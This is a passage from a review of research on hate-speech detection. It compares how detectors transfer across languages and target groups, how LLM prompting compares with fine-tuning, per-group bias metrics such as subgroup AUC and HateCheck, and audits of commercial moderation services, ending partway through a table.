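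When Nozza removed the interjections from the data, the score for training on Spanish and testing on Italian rose from 0.34 to 0.63. The score in the opposite direction rose only from 0.46 to 0.48, so the two datasets must also differ in some other way. Adding a little training data in the test language helped in both directions. Adding 1% of the Italian training set, or about 25 tweets, to the English and Spanish data raised the score on Italian from 0.44 to 0.66.

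Oddly, for English tweets about immigrants, training on English gave the worst score in the table's comparison of training languages. The detector had relied on hashtags from the data collection, such as #SendThemBack, and flagged even harmless tweets that used them. The Italian and Spanish training data didn't contain these hashtags, so a detector trained on either language couldn't learn the same mistake. Removing the hashtags from the English data raised the score from 0.37 to 0.44, which is still poor.

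Nozza also showed that the official ranking could have hidden differences between the two targets. A detector trained on English and Spanish had a macro-F1 of 0.71 on Italian posts about immigrants and 0.44 on those about women. With the two targets merged in both training and testing, the score was 0.51, from which a reader could not tell that the detector struggled mainly with one target.

### Prompting instead of training

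LLMs can avoid some of these problems because they don't need HatEval's training data. Plaza-del-Arco, Nozza and Hovy (2023), in *Respectful or Toxic?*, asked Google's FLAN-T5 whether each tweet was respectful or toxic, without giving it any examples. The model scored a macro-F1 of 0.65 in English, about the same as the 2019 winner, and 0.63 in Spanish. It had already been trained on toxicity detection, so the task wasn't entirely new.

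*Comparing Fine-Tuning, Zero and Few-Shot Strategies with Large Language Models* (Pan, García-Díaz and Valencia-García, 2024) compared prompting and fine-tuning on the same model, the small open LLM Zephyr. With five hateful and five harmless tweets in the prompt, Zephyr scored 0.70 on English HatEval. After fine-tuning on the HatEval training data, it scored only 0.57. On EDOS, fine-tuning worked better, scoring 0.87 against 0.71 with examples in the prompt. The model evidently responds well to fine-tuning, and its low HatEval score comes from the mismatch between that dataset's English training and test tweets.

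Training a model still gives the best results when the test tweets resemble the training tweets. Dang, Mitrović and Granitzer (2026), in *Toward Generalized Cross-Lingual Hateful Language Detection with Web-Scale Data*, report a macro-F1 of 0.77 for an ordinary BERT on English HatEval. But they tested it on 1,000 tweets, the size of the official development set, rather than on the official test set of 3,000, so their score isn't directly comparable with the 0.65 from 2019.

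*Can Prompting LLMs Unlock Hate Speech Detection across Languages?* (Ghorbanpour, Dementieva and Fraser, 2025) drew its Spanish training and test tweets at random from the same data. A fine-tuned model scored 0.83, and the best prompted LLM 0.69. The paper also tested both approaches on HateCheck, a set of short cases written to expose particular weaknesses, such as flagging a slur in a harmless sentence. There the fine-tuned model fell to 0.68, while the best prompted LLM reached 0.86. All the LLMs in these HatEval comparisons were small and are now dated, so current ones may do better.

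A better model won't necessarily agree more with HatEval's labels, however. Pan and colleagues found that the prompted Zephyr often didn't flag tweets against illegal immigration that HatEval labels as hateful. One such tweet only called the situation outrageous and added hashtags demanding a merit-based system and an end to illegal immigration. The fine-tuned version had learned to flag such tweets, which counted as correct, but the prompted model's answer was probably better under the United Nations definition.

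## What happens when a detector trained on one target meets another

Platforms have to catch hate against many groups for which nobody has labelled any posts. Xi and Singh (2024) point out that researchers usually evaluate detectors without considering whom the posts attack, and that detectors fail on targets missing from their training data. To measure how well detectors transfer from one kind of data to another, researchers train a detector on hate against one target and test it on hate against another.

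### Race, disability and sexual orientation

Burnap and Williams (2016), in *Us and them*, collected tweets from the two weeks after three news events. For race they used Barack Obama's 2012 re-election, for disability the opening of the London Paralympics that year, and for sexual orientation the basketball player Jason Collins's 2013 announcement that he was gay. Crowdworkers labelled a random sample of 2,000 tweets about each event. After the researchers dropped disputed tweets, 70 were hateful about race, 51 about disability and 183 about sexual orientation.

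The detectors used words, a list of hateful terms, and pairs of grammatically connected words. The pairs were meant to capture phrases such as "send them home", which set "them" apart from "us". The table gives the F1 score on hateful tweets.

| Trained on | Tested on race | Tested on disability | Tested on sexual orientation |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Race | 0.74 | 0 | 0.18 |
| Disability | 0 | 0.75 | 0 |
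| Sexual orientation | 0.44 | 0 | 0.49 |

In four of the six transfers, the detector found no hateful tweets. The two exceptions involve race and sexual orientation, probably because Collins is Black and some people attacked him for both.

These zeros look worse than they are because the detector was trained on 51 hateful tweets, all about the Paralympics. It mostly learned how people mock Paralympic athletes, which helps little with tweets about an American election. The event changed along with the target, so the experiment can't show which caused the failure.

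Burnap and Williams also trained one detector on all three kinds of hate. Its F1 was 0.68, against an average of 0.66 for the separate detectors, and they concluded that mixing the data helped. But the combined data contained 395 hateful tweets, while the three separate sets contain only 304 in total, and they don't explain the difference.

A second combined detector, which also had to identify the trait under attack, did use the same 304 tweets. It caught 148 of them and raised 48 false alarms, while the separate detectors caught 141 and raised 33. Both approaches have an F1 of 0.59 when the tweets are pooled, so combining the data made no real difference.

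### From general data to a single target

A platform with no data on a particular target could train a detector on general hate speech instead. *Emotionally Informed Hate Speech Detection* (Chiril, Pamungkas and colleagues, 2021) compared this with training on data about specific targets. The general data came from two Twitter datasets that cover hate against any group, one of them by Davidson and colleagues. The specific data were racist and sexist tweets from Waseem and Hovy's dataset, misogynistic tweets from the AMI tasks and HatEval, and HatEval's tweets about immigrants.

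They tried six kinds of model, from a simple word-based classifier to BERT. The table shows recall averaged over hateful and harmless tweets for whichever model had the best F1. A program that labels everything harmless gets 0.50 on this measure.

| Tested on | General data | Specific data, including this topic | Specific data, without this topic |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Racism | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.51 |
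| Sexism | 0.59 | 0.83 | 0.55 |
| Misogyny | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Hate against immigrants | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.59 |

Chiril and colleagues concluded that several specific datasets together make better training data than one general dataset. The first three rows support this, but the specific detectors had an unfair advantage. Unlike the general detectors, they were trained and tested on parts of the same datasets, so their training and test data came from the same searches and annotators and, for racism, probably included tweets by the same nine people.

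Immigrants are the exception, probably because HatEval's English training and test tweets don't match. Chiril and colleagues tested the specific detectors only on the test tweets, but tested the general ones on the whole dataset.

The last column shows results for detectors trained on hate about three topics and tested on a fourth. Chiril and colleagues found these results encouraging, because existing data might make up for missing data on a new target. But the F1 of 0.60 they report for racism is misleading. They calculated it from average precision and average recall, which inflates the score of a detector that flags almost nothing. An average recall of 0.51, together with the accuracy they report, means that the detector caught only about 1% of the racist tweets.

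The result for misogyny is much better, but that detector had trained on sexist tweets, which are also about women. When Chiril and colleagues trained it only on hate related to ethnicity, average recall on misogyny fell from 0.65 to 0.53. Average recall on hate against immigrants fell from 0.59 to 0.53 when they removed the racist tweets and trained only on hate against women. The limited transfer came mostly from training on hate against the same or a similar target.

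### Ten target groups compared

The most thorough comparison is *How Hate Speech Varies by Target Identity* by Yoder, Ng and colleagues (2022). They used datasets whose annotators had recorded the group each post attacked, and excluded datasets restricted to particular groups, such as HatEval. They built collections of posts for ten groups, each 30% hateful, with an equal amount of the hate speech drawn from each of four English datasets. The sources included news comments, Twitter, Reddit, YouTube, Gab and the white supremacist forum Stormfront.

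This design addresses the main weakness of the earlier experiments by drawing each group's posts from the same four datasets in the same proportions. If all the hate against women came from Reddit and all the hate against Jews from Gab, a detector trained on one group could fail on the other because the website changed rather than the target.

For each group, Yoder and colleagues trained DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, on 60% of the posts, then tested it on the remaining 40% and on the test posts for every other group. They repeated this five times and averaged the results. The table gives the F1 on hateful posts for seven of the ten groups.

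| Trained on hate against | Women | LGBTQ+ people | Black people | Asian people | Latinos | Jews | Muslims and Arabs |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Women | **0.70** | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| LGBTQ+ people | 0.29 | **0.72** | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Black people | 0.29 | 0.24 | **0.78** | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| Asian people | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.40 | **0.72** | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.36 |
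| Latinos | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.39 | 0.45 | **0.68** | 0.36 | 0.30 |
| Jews | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.18 | **0.80** | 0.26 |
| Muslims and Arabs | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.57 | **0.77** |

The other three groups were men, white people and Christians. Across all ten groups, 70 of the 90 transfers had an F1 below 0.40. When 30% of posts are hateful, a program that flags every post has an F1 of 0.46, and only ten of the 90 transfers scored higher.

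Transfer also depends on direction. The detector trained on hate against Muslims and Arabs had an F1 of 0.57 on antisemitism, but the one trained on antisemitism scored only 0.26 on hate against Muslims and Arabs. The antisemitism detector performed best of all on its own target but had the worst average performance on the other targets.

The collections ranged from about 1,800 training posts each for Christians and men to almost 28,000 for women, and the detector trained on hate against women transferred best. But size can't be the whole explanation, because the detector for hate against men averaged 0.33 on the other groups, while the one for LGBTQ+ people averaged 0.21 with nearly six times as many training posts.

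The scores on the diagonal may be slightly too high. Some groups had too few hateful posts in a dataset, so Yoder and colleagues repeated some posts. If they did this before separating training and test posts, as the order of their description suggests, copies of the same post could have ended up in both sets. That would exaggerate the drop in scores on other groups, but it wouldn't explain why transfers did worse than flagging every post.

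Immigrants aren't among the ten groups. The closest group is Latinos, whom Americans often abuse as immigrants, but we can't tell from these results how a detector trained to detect racism would classify a post about Syrian refugees in Germany.

When Yoder and colleagues plotted the detectors by how similarly they performed, the target groups clustered by category. Religious groups were close together, as were racial and ethnic groups, and women were near men and LGBTQ+ people. The researchers then merged the posts by category and repeated the experiment.

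| Trained on | Race and ethnicity | Religion | Gender and sexuality |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Race and ethnicity | **0.77** | 0.74 | 0.42 |
| Religion | 0.56 | **0.79** | 0.30 |
| Gender and sexuality | 0.48 | 0.48 | **0.71** |

A detector trained on racial hate was almost as good at finding religious hate as one trained on religious hate. Yoder and colleagues suggest that this is because hate speech often blurs race and religion. They also put posts that fit two categories into both collections, so some posts may have appeared in both the training data for race and the test data for religion.

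Detectors trained on hate speech about race or religion did not transfer well to hate speech about gender and sexuality. A detector trained on racism and antisemitism would therefore do poorly at catching misogyny.

### Hate against men, white people and Christians

Hate speech datasets often include attacks on groups that hold more power in society. Yoder and colleagues call these groups dominant, and in the English-speaking countries of Europe and North America they count men, white people and Christians among them. Theorists such as Judith Butler and Robin Lakoff argue that such attacks differ fundamentally from hate against marginalised groups, because they don't evoke a history of violence and oppression or carry the same threat that it will continue. Some activists have asked platforms to treat attacks on dominant groups as less serious.

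If the theorists are right about the language as well as the harm, these posts might confuse a detector. Yoder (2022), in *Hating who?*, asks whether removing them would give a clearer signal.

In the first test, another transfer experiment, a detector trained on hate against marginalised groups had an F1 of 0.73 on those groups and 0.61 on dominant ones. A detector trained on hate against dominant groups had an F1 of 0.58 on dominant groups and 0.42 on marginalised ones. The first detector did better even on hate against dominant groups, but it had 21 times as many training posts, so the comparison is weak evidence of how similar the two kinds of hate are.

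The second test was better designed. Yoder and colleagues took seven datasets and replaced the hate against dominant groups with other hateful posts, keeping each dataset's size and share of hate the same. Removing hate against any group makes the remaining hate more uniform, which could raise scores by itself. To check for this, they also removed hate against other groups that appeared about as often as the dominant ones.

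Removing hate against dominant groups significantly improved detection in two of the seven datasets. Removing hate against the comparison groups also improved it in two, and made it worse in one. There is therefore no good evidence that hate against dominant groups in particular worsens detection.

This doesn't settle the argument about harm. Yoder and colleagues think the difference probably lies in how people who know a society interpret the words. In one of their datasets, annotators rated hate against dominant groups as less severe on average. A platform could reasonably give such posts lower priority, but that would have to be a policy decision, because removing them from the training data won't improve its detector.

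The "dominant" groups are also less uniform than the label implies. Words typical of hate against them include "catholic", "redneck" and "trash". The Ku Klux Klan has targeted Catholics as outsiders, and the other two words insult white people for being poor.

### Names, stereotypes and moral language

Yoder and colleagues' results support Warner and Hirschberg's idea that each kind of hate has its own vocabulary. The words that most distinguished hate against each group were mostly names for the group, many of them slurs. The rest often came from the group's history, stereotypes about it or current politics. "Oven" and "gas" were typical of antisemitism, "terrorist" and "bomb" of hate against Muslims and Arabs, "bathroom" of hate against LGBTQ+ people, and "BLM" (Black Lives Matter) of hate against Black people.

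Learning to associate bombs with Muslims doesn't help a detector flag a joke about Jews and ovens. A person recognises both because she knows the stereotype of the Muslim terrorist and knows about the Holocaust. A small model like DistilBERT has far less of that knowledge than a current LLM, so these scores are a poor guide to how the newest models would do.

Hate against different groups could still have something in common even when the vocabulary differs. In *Cultural Targets, Structural Frames, Binding Morals*, Ferrara (2026) looked for common features across languages in Singapore, where people discuss the same groups in English, Chinese and Malay. He started with 31 million posts and comments from 2025, mostly from Facebook, and found 1.76 million comments that mentioned one of 11 groups. An open LLM, Phi-4, identified 3,323 of these as hateful and labelled the threat each one described,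 its moral language and its emotion.

Ferrara measured how much each feature varied by language with Cramér's V, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

| Feature of the hateful comments | Variation by language (V) |
|---|---:|
| Group attacked | 0.25 |
| Kind of threat | 0.15 |
| Moral language | 0.08 |
| Emotion | 0.07 |

Hateful comments in English attacked a broad range of groups, especially Muslims, mainland Chinese and LGBTQ+ people. Those in Chinese concentrated on mainland Chinese and Chinese Singaporeans, and those in Malay on religion and LGBTQ+ people. But the most common moral theme in all three languages was purity and degradation, which appeared in 55% of the English comments, 59% of the Chinese and 75% of the Malay.

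Ferrara suggests that a detector based on the kind of threat would transfer between languages better than one based on the group attacked. This is plausible, but he didn't build such a detector. It might not transfer well between targets, because the kind of threat depended on the target. Hateful comments about Christians presented them as a religious threat 63% of the time, while those about migrant workers most often presented them as an economic threat (35%). A detector trained on complaints about stolen jobs would miss most hate against Christians.

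The moral language may also be less uniform than it seems. Phi-4 labelled machine translations of the Chinese and Malay comments, and translation could have removed differences in how people expressed themselves. Labels by readers of the original languages agreed only moderately with those based on the translations (kappa of 0.56). The emotion labels could hardly vary, since the model labelled at least 94% of the hateful comments in every language as containing contempt.

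### General and safety-trained detectors on Polish misogyny

In the November 2026 study that introduced the Polish misogyny dataset, Gajewska also tested how well general detectors transfer to hate against women. She trained Polish versions of BERT on 693 comments from the misogyny dataset or on 800 posts from BAN-PL, a general collection of harmful and offensive posts from the Polish social network Wykop. She also tested two "guard" models that other teams had trained to flag several kinds of unsafe text, including hate. The table gives macro-F1 scores.

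| Detector | Trained on | General test | Misogyny test |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| BERT | General data | 0.875 | 0.568 |
| BERT | Misogyny | – | 0.753 |
| HerBERT | General data | 0.830 | 0.507 |
| HerBERT | Misogyny | – | 0.760 |
| HerBERT-Guard | Safety data | 0.749 | 0.686 |
| Bielik-Guard | Safety data | 0.875 | 0.632 |

BERT and HerBERT each lost more than 30 points on misogyny after training on general data. BERT was worse at recognising misogynistic comments than neutral ones, while HerBERT was worse on neutral comments, apparently because it flagged too many of them as misogynistic. Both models did much better after training on misogyny, so the comments weren't simply too hard for models of this kind.

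The evidence is mixed for Gajewska's conclusion that broad safety training can help a detector transfer to a specific kind of hate. HerBERT-Guard lost only 6 points between the two tests, but Bielik-Guard lost 24, although its training data explicitly covered discrimination by gender. The size of the drop is also a misleading measure. BERT had trained on posts from BAN-PL, so the general test used the kind of data it had trained on, whereas both tests used data that was new to the guard models. HerBERT-Guard's drop was small partly because it had done worst of the four on the general test.

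The misogyny test also had only 174 comments, so chance alone makes an accuracy figure uncertain by about 7 points in either direction. The gap between BERT's two scores on misogyny is far too large to be chance, but chance could explain HerBERT-Guard's 6-point drop and its lead over Bielik-Guard. Even with the guard models included, training on misogyny itself gave the best result.

### How much of the drop comes from the target

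The Polish scores don't establish that misogyny is too unlike other hate for general detectors to recognise, because the platform, topic and labelling method changed along with the target. The general posts came from Wykop and the misogyny comments from Facebook. All the Facebook comments were about one controversy, so a model trained on some of them had also learned about the topic. BAN-PL draws on moderators' decisions to remove content, whereas two LLMs and an expert labelled the Facebook comments. Gajewska acknowledges the narrow topic and recommends that future studies separate the effect of the target from those of language and dataset.

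Detectors often lose as much when the targets stay similar. In studies that Yin and Zubiaga reviewed, two leading detectors trained on Waseem and Hovy's dataset lost around 30 points of macro-F1 on HatEval, although both datasets contain hate against women. BERT lost between 2 and 30 points when another team tested it across four datasets, including Waseem and Hovy's. *Causality Guided Representation Learning for Cross-Style Hate Speech Detection* (2025) describes detectors failing consistently when they move to a new platform.

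Yin and Zubiaga attribute these losses to how researchers build datasets. In Waseem and Hovy's dataset, they point to the subjects of the tweets as well as the few prolific users. Words such as "football" and "announcer" were closely associated with hate there, but they would not help a detector on tweets about other subjects, even if the target were the same.

The labels can also change, even within one dataset. To reduce Davidson and colleagues' three labels to two, *Self-Train, Then Buy* (2026) counted a tweet as hate if most annotators had called it only offensive but at least one had called it hate speech. Such tweets make up 69.8% of its hate examples from that dataset, and a team that followed the majority label would have labelled none of them hateful.

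Even two teams that use the same dataset may not have the same tweets. Researchers often published only the tweets' identification numbers, which stop working when someone deletes a tweet. When Madukwe, Gao and Xue tried to download one popular dataset of 80,000 tweets, they could retrieve only 18,943 (*In Data We Trust*, 2020).

*ToxSyn-PT* (2025) found that Portuguese detectors trained on ordinary toxic comments failed on hate against minorities, and vice versa. As in the Polish experiment, though, the datasets differed in more than their target, because the posts in the paper's own minority dataset were synthetic.

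One large study suggests that the target matters much less when everything else stays the same. In *Large-Scale Hate Speech Detection with Cross-Domain Transfer*, Toraman, Şahinuç and Yilmaz (2022) labelled tweets about gender, race, religion, politics and sports as hate speech, offensive or neither. When tested on a subject they had not been trained on, detectors kept on average 96% of their performance in English and 92% in Turkish. Gender and religion transferred best and sports worst.

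These results are hard to reconcile with Yoder and colleagues', since both teams tried to keep the source of the posts constant. But the tasks differed, because Toraman and colleagues' detectors also had to recognise offensive and harmless tweets, and swearing is probably much the same whether the subject is religion or football. Yoder and colleagues measured only how well detectors found hate, which should differ most between targets. Their measure is more relevant to a platform that wants to remove hate speech but leave ordinary swearing alone.

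The target therefore probably accounts for part of the drop. In Yoder and colleagues' data, detectors trained on racial hate transferred much better to religion than to gender, which we wouldn't expect if differences between datasets had caused the whole drop. But the 31-point drop in the Polish study can't be used to estimate the target's effect, because nobody knows how much of it came from the move to Facebook.

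### A cleaner experiment

To isolate the effect of the target, researchers would have to collect posts about every group from the same platforms and months, using comparable search terms. The same annotators would have to label all the posts under one definition of hate. Each group's collection would need the same number of posts, the same share of hate and a similar mixture of slurs and politely worded stereotypes, since a detector trained on slurs might miss polite stereotypes about any group.

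*When Does Hate Transfer?* (2026) trained a detector on each of 14 languages, tested each detector on all the other languages, and also built a training set with equal amounts of every language. The same design would work for target groups, with immigrants included this time.

The experiment would also need a comparison in which only the platform changes. Researchers could train a detector on misogyny from Reddit, then test it on other Reddit posts containing misogyny, Reddit posts containing hate against immigrants, and Facebook posts containing misogyny. If it did worse on the Reddit posts about immigrants than on the Facebook posts about women, the change of target would have mattered more than the change of platform. With about 1,000 test posts of each kind, the uncertainty in accuracy would be roughly 3 points.

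A further version could replace the names of groups with a neutral marker, much as Vidgen and colleagues did with hashtags about East Asia. If transfer then improved a lot, the detectors had mainly been failing to recognize unfamiliar names, and a longer list of names might fix the problem. If it didn't, the detectors would also need examples of the stereotypes, which are much harder to list.

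## How general detectors err differently by target

A general detector can score well overall and still fail one group badly. Suppose a test contains 1,000 hateful posts attacking three groups.

| Group attacked | Hateful posts | Recall | Caught | Missed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 700 | 90% | 630 | 70 |
| B | 200 | 70% | 140 | 60 |
| C | 100 | 40% | 40 | 60 |
| All | 1,000 | 81% | 810 | 190 |

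Overall recall is 81%, but hate aimed at group C makes up 10% of all hate and 32% of the hate the detector misses. If the detector caught none of the hate aimed at C, overall recall would fall only to 77%, and a team that tracked only overall recall might not notice.

False alarms can also vary by group, and the same people can suffer from both false alarms and missed abuse. For example, a platform might leave up abuse of gay people but remove a gay user's post about his wedding.

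### How training produces the two errors

Training adjusts a detector to reduce its average error over all the training posts. If only a few of those posts attack refugees, the detector can get every one of them wrong and barely raise that average. Some datasets have no such posts, and *HateBench* (2025) names refugees as a group that detectors may struggle with for this reason.

Coded and indirect attacks cause misses even for groups that are common in the data, because they contain neither the slurs nor the group names that a detector has learned. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) audited five commercial moderation services and read a sample of 1,086 misses. Depending on the service, implicit hate made up 19% to 28% of the reasons they recorded for the misses, and unfamiliar names for the target made up another 8% to 15%.

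False alarms come from detectors learning to associate group names with hate. Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019), in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, collected 1.8 million online comments. Crowdworkers judged 8% of all the comments toxic, but 28% of those that mentioned gay people. The imbalance can be far worse in datasets built by searching for hate. Of the HateXplain sentences that Hartmann and colleagues selected for containing neutral names for minorities, 85% were labeled "hate speech".

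A detector trained on such data learns to treat the word "gay" as a sign of hate. Other words can outweigh it in a long comment, but a sentence like "I am a gay man" has few other words to do so. Dixon and colleagues identified this problem in 2018. According to Borkan and colleagues, that study found that the imbalance was a major source of false alarms and was worst in short comments.

Detectors also wrongly flag harmless posts in African American English. According to Hartmann and colleagues, Sap and colleagues found that surface features of this dialect were more strongly correlated with hate speech than those of "White-aligned English". The labels are one likely cause, since annotators who don't know the dialect can mistake friendly talk for abuse. Sap's later study of annotators' attitudes also found that conservatives rated posts in the dialect as more offensive. Keyword searches are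 probably another cause, because a search for a slur also collects posts by Black users who use the word among friends.

Dialect bias depends on who writes a post rather than whom it mentions, so a test that only swaps group names in standard English sentences can't detect it.

### Scores for each group

Researchers can compare a detector's errors across target groups by calculating recall and the false alarm rate (the share of harmless posts it flags) separately for each group. The results can vary by platform, because most detectors give each post a score and each platform chooses its own threshold for flagging. Two groups can have equal false alarm rates at one threshold and very different ones at another.

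Borkan and colleagues avoided choosing a threshold by using AUC, which measures how well a detector ranks posts:

AUC = P(a random harmless post scores lower than a random toxic post)

An AUC of 1 means every toxic post scores higher than every harmless one, and random scores would give 0.5. The test posts were split into those that mention a group *g* (*D*<sub>g</sub>) and the rest, called the background (*D*), and AUC was calculated for three combinations. In the formulas, + marks toxic posts and − marks harmless ones.

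| Measure | Formula | What a low score means |
|---|---|---|
| Subgroup AUC | AUC(*D*<sub>g</sub>⁻ + *D*<sub>g</sub>⁺) | The detector confuses toxic and harmless posts about the group |
| BPSN AUC (background positive, subgroup negative) | AUC(*D*⁺ + *D*<sub>g</sub>⁻) | Harmless posts about the group score too high, so false alarms are likely |
| BNSP AUC (background negative, subgroup positive) | AUC(*D*⁻ + *D*<sub>g</sub>⁺) | Toxic posts about the group score too low, so misses are likely |

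Suppose two harmless posts about Muslims score 0.3 and 0.7, and two toxic posts about Muslims score 0.8 and 0.9. The subgroup AUC is a perfect 1. But if two toxic posts about other people score 0.6 and 0.9, the harmless post at 0.7 scores higher than the toxic post at 0.6. One of the four pairs is then in the wrong order, so the BPSN AUC is 0.75. Any threshold low enough to catch the toxic post at 0.6 will also flag the harmless post at 0.7.

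A group's scores can also be too high without changing the order. To measure this, Borkan and colleagues defined the average equality gap. For harmless posts it is:

Negative AEG = ½ − P(a random harmless background post scores higher than a random harmless post about the group)

The gap ranges from −0.5 to 0.5, and a positive value means that harmless posts about the group tend to score higher than other harmless posts. A matching formula gives the gap for toxic posts.

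They applied these measures to two versions of Perspective API, using 77,000 artificial sentences built around 50 identity words. For the later version, Jigsaw had added harmless training examples for some of the words.

| Word in the sentence | BPSN AUC, first version | BPSN AUC, sixth version | Negative AEG, first version | Negative AEG, sixth version |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| homosexual | 0.43 | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
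| gay | 0.57 | 0.84 | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| lesbian | 0.67 | 0.98 | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| transgender | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| black | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.26 | 0.32 |

In the first version, a harmless sentence with "homosexual" scored higher than a toxic sentence without it more than half the time. The sixth version ranked the sentences much better, but four of the five gaps shrank only slightly and the one for "black" grew, so harmless sentences with these words still had inflated scores. BNSP AUC, which measures how reliably toxic sentences with a word score higher than harmless sentences without it, was at least 0.98 for all five words in both versions, so the errors were nearly all potential false alarms.

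On the real comments, the scores were lower and varied more between groups. The bias towards scoring comments as toxic was strongest for comments about Black, gay and Jewish people and weakest for those about men, Christians and Asians. Crowdworkers could not select immigrants as an identity, so the best-known measurements of this bias leave out one of the four target categories.

Separate scores for many groups are awkward to compare, and *HateXplain* (2020) combines them with a generalised mean:

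M<sub>p</sub> = ((1/N) × Σ m<sub>s</sub><sup>p</sup>)<sup>1/p</sup>

Here *m*<sub>s</sub> is the score for group *s* and N is the number of groups. If *p* is negative, low scores count for more. For the recalls of groups A, B and C above, the ordinary average is 0.67, while *p* = −5 gives 0.49. The lower number makes poor performance on one group easier to notice, but it doesn't identify the group.

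### HateCheck: one sentence, seven groups

Real posts about different groups also differ in other ways. *HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) controls for these differences by filling templates such as "I hate [group]" with each of seven groups: women, transgender people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants.

HateCheck has 3,728 short test cases, grouped into 29 tests. Eighteen tests cover hate, including threats, slurs and deliberate misspellings. The other 11 cover harmless sentences that resemble hate, such as "I love immigrants" or a complaint that quotes an insult. The team chose the tests after reviewing earlier research and interviewing 21 people at organisations that deal with online hate. Five annotators checked every case and agreed almost perfectly (Fleiss' kappa of 0.93), partly because the team had left out subjects that lacked a consensus,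 such as jokes.

The first results, from December 2020 and January 2021, are old but still show unequal treatment most clearly. The table gives accuracy on the 421 template cases for each group. One BERT detector was trained on a Twitter dataset by Davidson and colleagues, and the other on a larger one by Founta and colleagues.

| Group named | BERT, Davidson data | BERT, Founta data | Perspective API |
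|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Women | 34.9% | 52.3% | 80.5% |
| Transgender people | 69.1% | 69.4% | 80.8% |
| Gay people | 73.9% | 74.3% | 80.8% |
| Black people | 69.8% | 72.2% | 80.5% |
| Disabled people | 71.0% | 37.1% | 79.8% |
| Muslims | 72.2% | 73.6% | 79.6% |
| Immigrants | 70.5% | 58.9% | 80.5% |

The two BERT detectors had the same design and were tested on the same sentences, yet one did worst on women and the other on disabled people. Their training data must explain most of that difference. Davidson and colleagues' annotators tended to label sexist tweets offensive rather than hateful, and Röttger and colleagues counted offensive tweets as non-hateful in training. The detector trained on those tweets probably learned to classify abuse of women as non-hateful.

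A detector can score equally across target groups and still perform badly. SiftNinja, another commercial product, was only 23% to 28% accurate for every group because it missed 91% of the hateful cases. Perspective performed almost identically across groups, but it correctly classified only 54% of the positive sentences about them and 16% of the sentences that quoted hate to condemn it.

Current LLMs score close to perfect on HateCheck. *To Jev or Not?* (Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos, 2026) reports macro-F1 scores of 0.976 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, 0.974 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, and 0.960 for Jev, a cheaper model built to choose between fixed answers. HateCheck's cases have been public for years, so the models may have seen them in training. Sol scored much lower on real posts, with 0.776 on HateXplain and 0.682 on a collection of social media comments.

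Paschalides and colleagues don't break down the HateCheck results by target group. A macro-F1 of 0.976 corresponds to roughly 80 wrong answers. If all of these were among the 421 template cases for one group, accuracy for that group would be only about 80%. There is no evidence that the errors are concentrated in this way, but the overall score isn't enough to rule it out.

HateCheck also can't show how well a detector handles the stereotypes specific to each group, because its sentences have to make sense for all seven. It leaves out Jews and Asian people, as well as attacks on combined identities such as Black women.

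### Commercial services by group

Hartmann and colleagues sent five million queries to services from Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Jigsaw between March and August 2024. They compared eight target groups, which again did not include immigrants. The table shows results for three of the services on ToxiGen, a set of mostly machine-written texts with implicit hate. The measure is pinned AUC, which is calculated on an equal mix of posts about a group and posts from the whole dataset. A score of 50% is no better than chance.

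| Group | OpenAI | Perspective API | Google |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Women | 82% | 90% | 76% |
| Black people | 87% | 75% | 66% |
| Asian people | 86% | 85% | 75% |
| Latinos | 86% | 72% | 73% |
| Jews | 86% | 81% | 49% |
| Muslims | 85% | 86% | 50% |

The group for which detection is weakest depends on the service. Women had the lowest pinned AUC of any group with OpenAI's service but the highest with Perspective, so hate against women can't simply be harder to detect than other hate. Pinned AUC can mislead when some groups have a larger share of hateful posts than others, but Hartmann and colleagues had balanced the data within each group.

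Google's service flagged 385 of 400 texts about Jews, although 200 of the 400 were harmless. It must therefore have wrongly flagged at least 185 of the harmless texts.

The team tested whether the names themselves caused errors by replacing a minority's name in a sentence with that of the corresponding dominant group. Harmless sentences usually scored higher with the minority's name. The effect was largest for "gay", which raised scores by an average of 0.24, and smallest for Latinos and Asians. OpenAI's service seemed the least biased.

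Google's service showed no large effect for Muslims in the swap test, even though it raised many false alarms on texts about them. Hartmann and colleagues suspect that related words such as "Islam" caused the false alarms. A swap test covers only the words on its list, so a detector can do well on one and still be biased against the group.

### How far models disagree about the same sentence

Fasching and Lelkes (2025), in *Model-Dependent Moderation*, compared seven systems on a much wider range of targets. They combined 125 group names with "all" or "some", 55 hateful phrases and optional calls to action to produce 958,500 hateful sentences, or 7,668 per group. Each system rated every sentence, and the researchers converted the ratings to a common scale from 0 to 1.

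| Target category | Average rating | Standard deviation |
|---|---:|---:|
| Sexual orientation | 0.82 | 0.19 |
| Race | 0.79 | 0.23 |
| Gender | 0.77 | 0.22 |
| Religion | 0.74 | 0.25 |
| Immigration status | 0.69 | 0.27 |
| Interest groups, such as animal rights activists | 0.50 | 0.31 |

The models gave identical phrases lower and less consistent ratings when the phrases were about immigrants than when they were about race, gender or religion. The models may have learned this from platform rules, which only partially protect immigrants. But the group names include slurs as well as neutral terms, and a category with more slurs would get higher ratings for that reason alone.

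Fasching and Lelkes emphasise how much the systems disagree about a single group. Ratings for sentences about Christians ranged from 0.59 to 0.97. Much of that range reflects how strict each system is overall, since Mistral's moderation service averaged 0.94 across all groups. Comparing groups within one system therefore better shows how ratings vary by target.

| System | Christians | "Woke people" | Difference |
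|---|---:|---:|---:|
| OpenAI's moderation service | 0.814 | 0.417 | 0.397 |
| GPT-4o | 0.588 | 0.464 | 0.124 |
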